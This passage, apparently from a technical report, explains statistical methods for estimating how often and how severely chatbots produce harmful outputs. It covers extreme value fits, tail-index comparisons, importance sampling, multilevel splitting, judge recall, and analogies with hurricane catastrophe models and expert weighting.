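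In both plots, estimates from neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so they tend to agree even when they are all wrong. A level plot also doesn't show that the curve fits. To check the fit, the developer can plot the observed exceedances against those the fitted curve predicts, paying most attention to the largest.

### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator, a popular shortcut for heavy tails, is the average of ln(Y/u) over the values Y above the threshold u. If the tail is a power law, the estimator's standard error is ξ/√n. With n = 300 exceedances and ξ = 0.5, that is 0.029, compared with 0.087 for maximum likelihood.

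The Hill estimator is a poor choice for raw Bradley-Terry scores because their zero is arbitrary, and adding a constant to every score changes the estimate. Suppose the exceedances are exponential with a mean of 1, so that ξ is zero. With a threshold score of 2, the Hill estimate averages 0.36. If the developer adds 8 to every score, the average falls to 0.09.

The problem disappears if the developer first converts scores into harm with exp(k × score). The Hill estimate is then k times the average exceedance in score, and a constant added to every score cancels out. But the estimator can return only positive values, so its result implies a power law even when there isn't one. If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 2 and k is 1, harm is lognormal and its tail index is zero. The Hill estimate would be about 0.68 for the worst 1% of outputs and 0.48 for the worst 1 in 10,000. A steady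 decline as the threshold rises suggests that the tail is not a power law.

Belzile and Davison compared the methods on summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. The procedures based mostly on maximum likelihood chose thresholds from 14 to 53 millimetres and gave values of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of the once-in-100-years daily rainfall all lay between 108 and 125 millimetres. Estimates from the procedures based mostly on the Hill estimator ranged from 48 to 348 millimetres. The lowest is wrong, since 41 days in the record had more than 48.5 millimetres. The agreement within the first group is only weak evidence that those procedures extrapolate well, because the record is longer than 100 years and the estimates required little extrapolation.

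### Zhou's five gates

A tail index could be useful if it distinguished chatbots that look the same on simpler measures. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with four open language models of 3 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Each model continued 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard dataset for testing toxicity. The Detoxify classifier then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic.

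Zhou set five requirements, or gates, before the full runs. A pair of models has to meet all five before anyone compares their tail indices.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal means | The 95% interval for the difference in mean score lies within ±0.10 |
| Equal CVaR | The 95% interval for the difference in the average of the worst 10% lies within ±0.20 |
| Sample size | Each model has at least 500 exceedances |
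| Goodness of fit | An Anderson–Darling test, which compares the data with the fitted curve, does not reject the generalized Pareto for either model |
| Stability | Each model's ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentiles up or down |

The tolerances for the first two gates are on the logit scale, discussed below. These gates require positive evidence that the models are alike, because a test that passed models whenever it found no difference would be easy to pass with a small sample.

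If a pair clears the gates, Zhou counts the tails as different only if the 95% intervals for ξ don't overlap and the two estimates differ by more than 0.10. The number of exceedances needed from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ².

Detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ takes about 1,570 exceedances when ξ is near zero. It takes about 6,280 if the difference is 0.05, or if the difference is still 0.10 but ξ is near 1. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, 1,570 exceedances require 31,400 outputs, so 30,000 is slightly too few.

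Even 1,570 exceedances is an underestimate, because the formula assumes a more lenient test than Zhou's. In simulations with known tails, pairs with a true difference of 0.10 passed Zhou's test only about 46% of the time with that many exceedances. Pairs with a true difference of 0.15 passed 90% of the time with 1,500 exceedances. At most 4% of pairs with no difference passed.

### Three false positives

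The first false positive came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts. Zhou added random noise to the numbers that represent the input text inside Qwen, to see whether disturbing the model changed its tail. The estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with a moderate amount, a difference of 0.28. The goodness-of-fit test raised no objection. But each condition had only 100 exceedances, and the standard error of the difference was about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, and the difference had shrunk to 0.009. (The pilot's confidence intervals overlapped widely, so a careful reader might have been suspicious anyway.)

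The second concerned the scale of the scores. With Detoxify's probabilities and a threshold at the 95th percentile, the four estimates of ξ ran from 0.91 to 1.21, which would be extremely heavy tails. The generalized Pareto failed the goodness-of-fit test for three of the four models. Zhou then replaced each probability p with its logit,

logit = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which has no upper or lower limit. At the 99th percentile, the estimates on this scale were −0.004, −0.055, −0.099 and −0.179, and all four models passed the test.

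The third appeared when Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds on the logit scale. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 with non-overlapping intervals, and the pair passed the first four gates. No pair passed at any other threshold. Qwen's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds, so a gap of 0.139 at one threshold is weak evidence that the models differ. Zhou attributes the pair's failure at the stability gate to changes in Qwen's estimate at both neighbouring thresholds, but the published estimate barely changes between the 97th percentile (0.008) and the 99th (−0.004), so only the change at the 95th can be responsible.

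### How much the negative result shows

Zhou reports the final comparison at the 99th percentile, the only threshold where all four models passed the goodness-of-fit test. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had means and CVaRs similar enough to compare. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the 0.10 minimum, and their intervals overlapped. Zhou concludes that the tail index added nothing to the mean and CVaR, but acknowledges that this rests on a single pair and that a smaller difference could exist.

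The evidence is weaker than that because the top 1% of 30,000 outputs is only 300 exceedances, below the protocol's own minimum of 500. By Zhou's formula, 300 exceedances give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.23 or larger. The stability gate also can't work fully at the 99th percentile, because it needs a threshold two percentiles higher and none exists. The final comparison should have failed the sample size requirement and been left undecided.

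Zhou also tried a second scorer, which measured how improbable each continuation was under another language model. The generalized Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at all three thresholds. The highest-scoring continuations were oddities such as stray computer code and website boilerplate, so the tail mixed different kinds of text.

The study therefore covers two scorers, one dataset and one admissible pair of models. Neither scorer was a cost model trained on comparisons, and nobody has yet shown on real data that the protocol can detect a true difference in tails. The study's warnings about false positives are still well supported, because they depend on the statistics rather than on the chatbots tested.

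### The "true tail shape"

Zhou calls the ξ of about zero, estimated after the logit transform, the "true tail shape" and says the earlier estimates of 0.9 to 1.2 were an artefact of scores that can't exceed 1. The transform does fix the fit, but the study doesn't show that harm is proportional to the logit, and a different scale would give a different tail.

If the logits above the threshold have an exponential tail with scale s, the earlier argument about exponentials implies that the odds, p/(1 − p), have a power-law tail with index ξ = s. The probabilities have a ceiling of 1 and a tail index of −s. With s = 1, the same outputs have a tail index of 1 on the odds scale, 0 on the logit scale and −1 on the probability scale. If harm were proportional to the odds, its tail would be heavy.

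This also suggests another explanation for the estimates of ξ between 0.9 and 1.2 at the 95th percentile. Most of the scores there were probably very low. In the pilot, the worst tenth of outputs had an average probability of only 0.02, where the odds are almost the same, at 0.0204. A fit that starts at such low probabilities is largely a fit to the odds, and it is poor because the power law has to stop at a probability of 1. Saturation, the bunching of scores against a ceiling, can't explain these high estimates because it pushes estimates of ξ down. Zhou proves that they approach −1 when enough scores sit at the ceiling, and Mistral-Nemo's estimate at the 99th percentile of probability was −1.01.

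None of these scales measures harm, as three of Mistral-Nemo's most extreme outputs show. The classifier gave a threat to commit murder on a live stream a score of 0.9956, a football supporter's rant 0.9951 and a foul-mouthed quarrel with a driver 0.9978. These probabilities are nearly equal, but their logits are 5.4, 5.3 and 6.1 respectively, and the odds for the quarrel are twice those for the murder threat. Taking logits spreads out the scores, but they still measure the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic rather than how much damage the text does.

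Wadsworth and colleagues used the data to choose the scale, by estimating the power to which the data should be raised for the extreme value model to fit best. For values simulated from a normal distribution, the estimated power was between about 1.5 and 2, and using it reduced the error in the extrapolated levels. However, a scale that is good for extrapolation need not be proportional to harm. The most extreme observations also contained the least information about which power to use.

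The same problem arises with a cost model. The scores from Dai and colleagues' model are already logits of the probability of an "unsafe" label, so a developer who fits the tail of those scores is in effect following Zhou's advice. The developer still needs k from anchors to turn the fitted tail into a tail of harm.

Even a score with no upper limit can level off in practice, because careless answers limit the gaps that comparisons can reveal, and a network may give similar scores to everything worse than its training examples. The fitted ξ will then be negative. Belzile and colleagues warn that an estimate of exactly −1 lies on the boundary of what maximum likelihood can fit, and that the standard errors reported by most software are misleading for estimates between −1 and −0.5. A negative estimate is a reason to inspect the top scores, but it isn't evidence that harm has a maximum.

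Fitted maximums have been wrong even for temperature, which can be measured directly. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) describes two studies of the 2021 heatwave in the US Pacific Northwest. The researchers fitted extreme value distributions to summer temperatures from earlier years, and the upper limits of those distributions were below the temperatures that weather stations recorded during the heatwave.

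### What a fitted tail of scores supports

A good fit lets a developer use a test of 30,000 outputs to estimate the score that one output in 100,000 exceeds, with an interval that reflects the uncertainty. It can also show whether a new version of a chatbot produces more extreme scores than the old one on the same prompts, and it gives a sensible cut-off for sending outputs to human experts. These results describe only scores, so a fit can't account for dangers that the cost model scores too low, such as a working pathogen protocol, because those outputs never pass the threshold.

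The standard errors above assume independent outputs, but harmful outputs often come in clusters. A trick that gets round a chatbot's training in one conversation may work in hundreds. The extremal index measures this clustering and is one divided by the average size of a cluster of exceedances. If 300 exceedances come in clusters of ten near-copies, they contain about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the standard error of ξ rises from 0.06 to 0.18. Belzile and Davison found that ignoring dependence between successive observations badly biased the extrapolated levels. The simplest remedy is to keep only the highest score from each cluster.

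For someone who runs the chatbot, clustering also changes how outputs above a 1-in-1,000,000 level are spread across days. At a million independent outputs a day, about 37% of days would have no output above that level. If outputs above the level came in clusters of ten, about 90% of days would have none, but the other days would usually have around ten.

Finally, the fit describes one chatbot and one population of users. Rainfall in Venezuela shows the risk of relying on a simple fit to past records. Before 1999, such fits gave no particular cause for concern. In December 1999, more than 410 millimetres fell in a day, almost three times the previous record, and an estimated 30,000 people died. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, reanalysed the data, allowing for changes over time and uncertainty in the fit, and found the event much more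 plausible than earlier analyses had indicated.

Chatbots change faster than climates, and an update can shift the tail. Suppose an update doubles the share of outputs above the threshold from 1% to 2% and leaves σ at 1 and ξ unchanged. The 1-in-1,000,000 level rises from 9.2 to 9.9 above the threshold if ξ is zero, and from 198 to 281 if ξ is 0.5. A change in how people use the chatbot can matter more. Someone who draws 100 responses to each request and keeps the worst will see a 1-in-1,000,000 output about once in 10,000 requests, even if the chatbot hasn't changed since the developer tested it.

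## Estimating how often harmful outputs occur

Counting how often a chatbot produces something worse than a chosen example takes only a sample of outputs and a way to decide which ones are worse. It doesn't require k. But the worst outputs may be too rare to appear in the sample.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer tests n independent outputs and finds none harmful. If the true rate of harmful outputs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations could still have a true death rate of 1 in 100.

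By the same formula, 30,000 clean outputs show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million clean outputs, far more than an ordinary test set contains. At a billion queries a day, that rate would mean 100 harmful outputs daily. Measuring the rate with a standard error of 20% of its value would take about 25 harmful outputs, which would require about 250 million samples.

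### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Plain sampling does not distinguish a query that nearly produced a harmful answer from one that never would. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows a given behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small evaluation to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

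Their Gumbel-tail method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and then assumes that among the riskiest queries

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

The method fits this straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it. In extreme value theory, this amounts to assuming that the scores have a tail index, ξ, of zero. Ten values are enough because the method doesn't have to estimate ξ.

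A straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the 1-in-100 query and 10⁻⁴ for the 1-in-1,000 query. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases would shrink it to about 1.8, so the 1-in-100,000 query should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably not have seen the behaviour at all.

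Ten values give only a rough estimate of the slope, though. Even under ideal conditions, the estimate's standard error is about a third, and changing the slope by that much moves the last forecast to between 0.5% and 4%.

Jones and colleagues compared this method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and estimates the extremes from it. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests, the "behaviour" was one fixed sentence containing dangerous information. A language model can calculate the probability of a given sentence directly, without sampling, but that probability excludes every other way of giving the same information.

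The table shows the factor by which each method's estimates were typically off. The evaluations had 100 to 1,000 queries, except in the last row, where they had 1,000.

| Quantity to forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries with an elicitation probability above a set level | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output from 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 19 | 330 |

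(The second row uses the probability of a key word in the sentence, because the probabilities of whole sentences were too small.)

The log-normal method does badly because thousands of ordinary queries determine the curve, and they contain little information about the riskiest ones. It also tends to err in the more dangerous direction, underestimating the risk 72% of the time in the first row's test, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

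A typical miss by a factor of 47 is still large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger evaluations reduced the typical miss from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000.

The last row of the table concerns a risk that builds up over many queries. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, each query looks safe on its own, but the chance of at least one harmful output is over 99%.

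In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted any response that contained the key word. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for reusing the highest value from the evaluation, so extrapolation was a modest improvement.

These deployments were all less than a thousand times as large as the evaluations. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has tested the method over a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 queries to a billion. They also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. Real users change their requests when they learn what works, which could make the forecasts too low.

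### Reweighting outputs from a less safe model

The extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and sampling makes small ones expensive to measure. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They draw responses from an altered version of the chatbot that produces harmful outputs more often, then weight each response to correct for the alteration:

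estimated probability = average of [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x).

Here x is a response, P(x) is the probability that the original chatbot would write it, and Q(x) is the probability that the altered version would. The last term, h(x), is 1 if a judge classifies the response as harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original chatbot answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the altered version does so half the time. In the simplest case, every harmful response is 5,000 times as likely under the altered version, so it gets a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered version are harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 1 in 10,000, the original chatbot's true rate. If the developer took 500 samples from the original chatbot instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful.

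The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered version can write everything the original can. Individual estimates can still be far off if the two models tend to produce different kinds of harm. Suppose half of the original's harmful responses are of a kind the altered version writes only once in 10,000 times. About 95% of runs with 500 samples would miss that kind and estimate the risk at half its true value. The other 5% would contain one such response with a weight of 0.5, and would estimate the risk at more than ten times its true value. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the altered version whose estimates vary least.

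A test of importance sampling on five chatbots and 313 harmful requests compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Most estimates agreed closely. Overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and about 500 were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

The ordinary samples are a weak check on rates near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a set of 10,000 responses contains one harmful response on average but none 37% of the time, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests whose samples contained no harmful responses. Some of their estimates are far too small to confirm in practice with ordinary sampling, such as five in a trillion for one request to the chatbot Phi-4.

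Small changes in wording can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the chatbots. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording. An estimate for a single wording therefore doesn't reliably predict how the chatbot will respond when thousands of people ask for the same thing in different words.

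To forecast the risk from new queries, Angell and colleagues use the distribution of risk across the queries they have measured. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, then

P(at least one of n new queries has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of the measured queries have a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 queries will also have a risk above 10%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and the forecasts closely matched the other 70%.

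This was a fairly easy test. If they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, almost every request had versions in both groups, so the "unseen" queries were new wordings of familiar requests. The second group was also only 2.3 times as large as the first. The formula can't forecast risks higher than any in the evaluation, because F is 1 for those risks, which makes the forecast zero. Combining the two methods, as Angell and colleagues suggest, would help. Importance sampling would supply the elicitation probabilities, and the Gumbel-tail line would extend them.

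### Splitting a rare event into steps

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the chatbot's internal workings, and it starts from a given query. Another approach, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

P(score above the top level) = P(above level 1) × P(above level 2, given above level 1) × …

The method starts with a population of cases and keeps the top tenth, whose cutoff is the first level. It then makes slightly varied copies of those cases that stay above the level, and repeats. If one case in ten passes each level, seven levels reach cases as rare as one in ten million.

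In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used splitting to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The models were very small, with one to four layers, and the event was a model outputting one particular word or word fragment. Earlier methods that searched through possible inputs often found no cases and estimated the probability as zero.

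Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. Splitting was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Another method, which tends to overestimate, did better when underestimates counted much more, as they probably should for catastrophic harms.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a similar step-by-step search that needs only a chatbot's responses. They applied it to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of responses that consume excessive resources. But this probability is for prompts drawn from a distribution that the method constructs, so it isn't the rate that users would experience.

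Splitting suits a cost model trained on comparisons unusually well. Each level is a quantile, so the scores must rank responses correctly, but the gaps between them don't have to be accurate. If the scores bunch together at the top, though, splitting can't separate a severe harm from a catastrophic one.

### When the scorer misses 36% of severe outputs

All these methods need a way to decide which outputs count as harmful, and they use human judgements at this step. Angell and colleagues used a language model that grades responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted grades of 0.75 or more as harmful. A developer could instead use a cost model and count every output that scores above a reference example. Either way, the methods estimate how often the scorer flags an output, which may differ from how often outputs are harmful.

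Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the relationship in a paper on the social network Pinterest:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

Here r is recall, the share of harmful items that the scorer flags, and f is the share of harmless items that it flags.

The moderation model that Ji and colleagues trained missed 36% of severe responses, so r is 0.64. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion responses a day and one in a million is severe. The model would catch 640 of the 1,000 severe responses each day. If people remove all the false alarms, the estimated frequency is about 1 in 1,560,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000. When a test finds no severe responses, the upper bound on their frequency also rises, from 3/n to 3/(0.64n), or about 4.7/n.

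More samples would not correct this underestimate. Importance sampling with the same scorer would also converge to 64% of the true probability. The underestimate would be smaller if the developer counted unsafe responses of every grade, because the model identified 94% of those.

If the scorer always missed 36%, the developer could divide the estimate by 0.64, and the error would be small compared with the factors of 20 or 50 in the forecasts above. But recall can be much lower for some harms than for others. A scorer that doesn't recognise working pathogen protocols will report a rate near zero for them, however often the chatbot writes them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, similarly argues that a flagged rate near zero reveals almost nothing about the true rate when the judge's recall is about 0.2.

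Changes in recall can reverse a comparison between two versions of a chatbot. Suppose an update raises the number of severe responses from 1,000 to 1,200 a day but makes them more technical, so that recall falls from 64% to 40%. The scorer would detect 480 instead of 640, and the developer would report a 25% drop in severe responses when the true rate had risen by 20%.

False alarms raise the estimate instead, and for rare harms they matter far more. Without human checks, the moderation model's 2.65% false-alarm rate would make the measured rate in the example about 26,500 times the true rate.

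In principle, the developer can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

This correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, requires a very precise value of f when harm is rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and f is 2.65%. If the developer estimated f at 2.60%, the corrected rate would be about nine times too high, and at 2.70% it would be negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when a judge is poor at telling the two classes apart, because the denominator is then close to zero.

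When harmful outputs are rare, most of the outputs a scorer flags may be harmless, even if the scorer has no known false alarms. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. The test has produced no false positives in 13,000 people, but if its true false-positive rate were 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results would be real. By the 3/n formula, the false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 4,300.

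People can remove false alarms by checking flagged outputs, but finding missed severe responses is much harder. In the example where one response in a million is severe, about one in 2.8 million unflagged responses is severe. Reviewers would have to read more than eight million randomly chosen unflagged responses to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Dobi and colleagues reduce this work by using risk scores only to choose which items to label. Items with high scores are more likely to enter the sample, and the estimate weights each item to correct for this. At Pinterest, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Errors in the risk score don't bias the estimate, because every item has some chance of selection and a separate labeller decides whether it violates the policy. The labeller's errors can still bias it. A severe output with a very low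 score is still unlikely to enter the sample, and when one does, its large weight can dominate the estimate.

### Frequency without size

Even a perfect scorer and an unlimited sample would show only how often outputs cross the threshold, not how severe the harm could be. Suppose two chatbots each produce a workable poisoning plan once in a million responses. One chatbot's plans could sicken a household, while a tenth of the other's could poison a city's water supply. If any workable plan crosses the threshold, the estimated frequency is the same for both.

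Counting again at higher thresholds would distinguish the chatbots. The developer could use harmful plans affecting a household, an apartment block and a city as reference examples, and estimate how often each chatbot produces something worse than each example. But these rates are harder to estimate at higher thresholds because fewer outputs cross them, and the developer would still need a separate estimate of severity to calculate an expected loss.

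## Calibrating severity against losses, as catastrophe models do

Property insurers also need to combine the frequency of disasters with their cost, and they too have records of only a few of the worst. They use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of disasters and add up the damage. A developer could use the same structure, with a comparison-based score in place of the wind speed that a hurricane model uses to estimate damage.

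NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, divides a catastrophe model into four parts. The hazard part is a catalogue of simulated events, each with a location, a strength and an annual rate. The exposure data describe the buildings that the events could damage. A vulnerability function converts the strength of the event at a building into a damage ratio, the share of its value that the building loses on average. The financial part applies the terms of the policy, such as deductibles and limits.

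### Five storms worked by hand

Suppose an insurer covers 500 seaside houses worth $400,000 each, or $200 million in total. Each owner pays the first $8,000 of any damage. The catalogue contains only five storms, and every house suffers the average damage for each storm.

| Peak gust | Annual rate | Damage ratio | Insurer's loss | Rate × loss | Rate of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
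| 90 mph | 0.100 | 3% | $2 million | $200,000 | 0.155 |
| 110 mph | 0.040 | 10% | $16 million | $640,000 | 0.055 |
| 130 mph | 0.010 | 30% | $56 million | $560,000 | 0.015 |
| 150 mph | 0.004 | 55% | $106 million | $424,000 | 0.005 |
| 170 mph | 0.001 | 85% | $166 million | $166,000 | 0.001 |

The 130 mph storm does $60 million of damage, of which the owners pay $4 million and the insurer pays $56 million. Since the storm comes once in 100 years on average, it costs the insurer an average of $560,000 a year. The five contributions add up to an average annual loss of $1.99 million.

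The last column gives the exceedance curve, which shows how often losses reach each level. Storms that cost at least $106 million have a combined rate of 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years. This curve covers single storms. Insurers also use an aggregate version, which adds up the losses from all the storms in a year.

Doubling the worst storm's rate would raise the average annual loss by only 8%, but the insurer would then face a $166 million loss once in 500 years instead of once in 1,000.

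Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* explains that neighbouring properties often suffer very different amounts of damage in the same wind, for reasons no model can capture. Modellers therefore put a probability distribution around each average damage ratio and call this variation secondary uncertainty.

### Where the rates and damage ratios come from

Modellers first estimate the rates from historical records. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) lists 75 hurricane landfalls in Florida over 125 years. Twenty-six were in Category 1, the weakest class, and three were in Category 5, the strongest. Three events give a rate of once in 42 years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from once in 14 years to once in 200. Modellers narrow this range with physical evidence, such as how air pressure, storm size and friction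 over land affect the wind.

For damage ratios, the commission requires modellers to combine insurance claims with engineering analysis, and to support that analysis with laboratory tests, field tests or inspections after storms. The engineering analysis matters most at the highest wind speeds, where there are few claims. The damage ratio also can't exceed 100%, because a house can't lose more than its whole value. If the worst storm in the example destroyed every house, the insurer would lose $196 million, only 18% more than in the table.

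### What Hurricane Andrew showed

Before 1992, few insurers trusted catastrophe models. Many relied on their own short claims histories, according to Churney and Ma (2012) of the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, and until 1989 no disaster anywhere had cost insurers more than $1 billion. Post writes in *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today* that insurers estimated possible hurricane losses from the premiums they collected, whereas models use the value of the property. Karen Clark, who founded AIR, told Business Insurance that people thought the worst case was about $7 billion, while the first hurricane model put it as high as $60 billion.

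Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992 and cost insurers $15.5 billion. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) reports that the industry's early projections were around $5 billion and that at least 11 insurers became insolvent. Within hours of landfall, AIR had produced an estimate of $13 billion. (Insurance Journal describes this as a figure that losses could exceed, but Churney and Ma give it as the upper end of AIR's estimate, which would make it too low.)

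Hurricane Andrew, which came ashore about 20 miles south of downtown Miami, was far from the worst case. AIR's catalogue already contained Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers over $40 billion, and Clark (1992) wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew should not have surprised anyone.

AIR's estimate tested its exposure data and vulnerability functions, since the firm already knew the storm's track and strength. One storm provides very little evidence of whether the catalogue's annual rates were right. The people who described the estimate as a success also had a commercial interest in such models, although the final losses and the insolvencies are documented.

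Andrew also shows how much exposure matters. Insurance Journal reports that the same storm on the same track would now cost insurers $70 billion to $100 billion, at least 4.5 times as much as in 1992, because construction costs have risen and far more property stands in its path. An estimate based only on claims from when Florida had less property would miss most of that loss.

### Outside review

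Florida created its commission in 1995 so that insurers could not simply pick a convenient model when setting prices. A team of meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists visits each modelling firm and inspects its trade secrets. The commission then votes on whether the model meets its standards, which it revises every two years. (In November 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics and meteorology.)

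One standard requires a model to reproduce insurers' losses from past hurricanes without bias. This tests the model well on ordinary storms but poorly on the tail. In a demonstration, the reviewers measured how much of the uncertainty in losses came from each input. In Category 1 storms, the shape of the wind field accounted for 38% and the radius of the strongest winds for 17%. In Category 5 storms, the figures were 2% and 89%. A model could therefore do well on mild storms even if it handled the radius badly, though the radius is the most important input for severe ones.

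The commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, and says accuracy cannot always mean matching known facts exactly, so accepted models can disagree. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026) reports four commercial models' loss estimates for the same insured buildings.

| Model | Average annual loss | 1-in-100-year loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
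|---|---|---|---|
| RMS | $413 million | $6.8 billion | $21.0 billion |
| Verisk | $491 million | $8.5 billion | $22.4 billion |
| Impact Forecasting | $345 million | $5.8 billion | $15.9 billion |
| Cotality | $325 million | $5.9 billion | $14.6 billion |

The models' highest estimate of the 1-in-1,000-year loss is about 1.5 times their lowest. They agree much more closely than the logistic and normal links in the earlier example, which differed by a factor of 46, although that example extended to a one-in-a-million level. The models may also share errors, because they are based on the same few storms. The association warns in its report that calibration against actual losses rests on "very sparse data".

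Revising a catastrophe model can also change its loss estimates. The value of the insured property rose by 12% between November 2024 and November 2025. Impact Forecasting used the same version of its model in both years, and its estimate of the 1-in-1,000-year loss rose by 9.5%. Cotality used a new version, and its estimate fell by 5.4%.

The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) combines six accepted models, ranked by expected loss, with weights of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. This makes prices less dependent on any one firm's model, but the most pessimistic model gets only 5% of the weight even if it is right.

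### Weighting experts by their record

When modellers have no claims data or physical tests, they have to ask experts. Roger Cooke's Classical Model is a method for deciding how much to trust each expert. The experts first answer seed questions, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each quantity, they estimate the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers fall below the expert's lowest value, 45% between the lowest value and the median, 45% between the median and the highest value, and 5% above the highest value. Over 20 questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) explains that the calibration score is the p-value of a test comparing the actual counts with the expected ones. Counts of 2, 8, 9 and 1 give a score of 0.83. An overconfident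 expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 gets 0.006.

The analyst calculates each expert's weight by multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and sets the weight to zero if calibration is below a cut-off. If both experts passed the cut-off and had equally narrow ranges, the first would get about 140 times the weight of the second. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

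A tail estimate should average the experts' distributions rather than the endpoints of their ranges, so that it preserves the view of an expert who expects a catastrophe. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities.

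Experts do need testing. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues later examined 49 studies with 530 experts. They weighted each expert by performance on some of the seed questions, then tested the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

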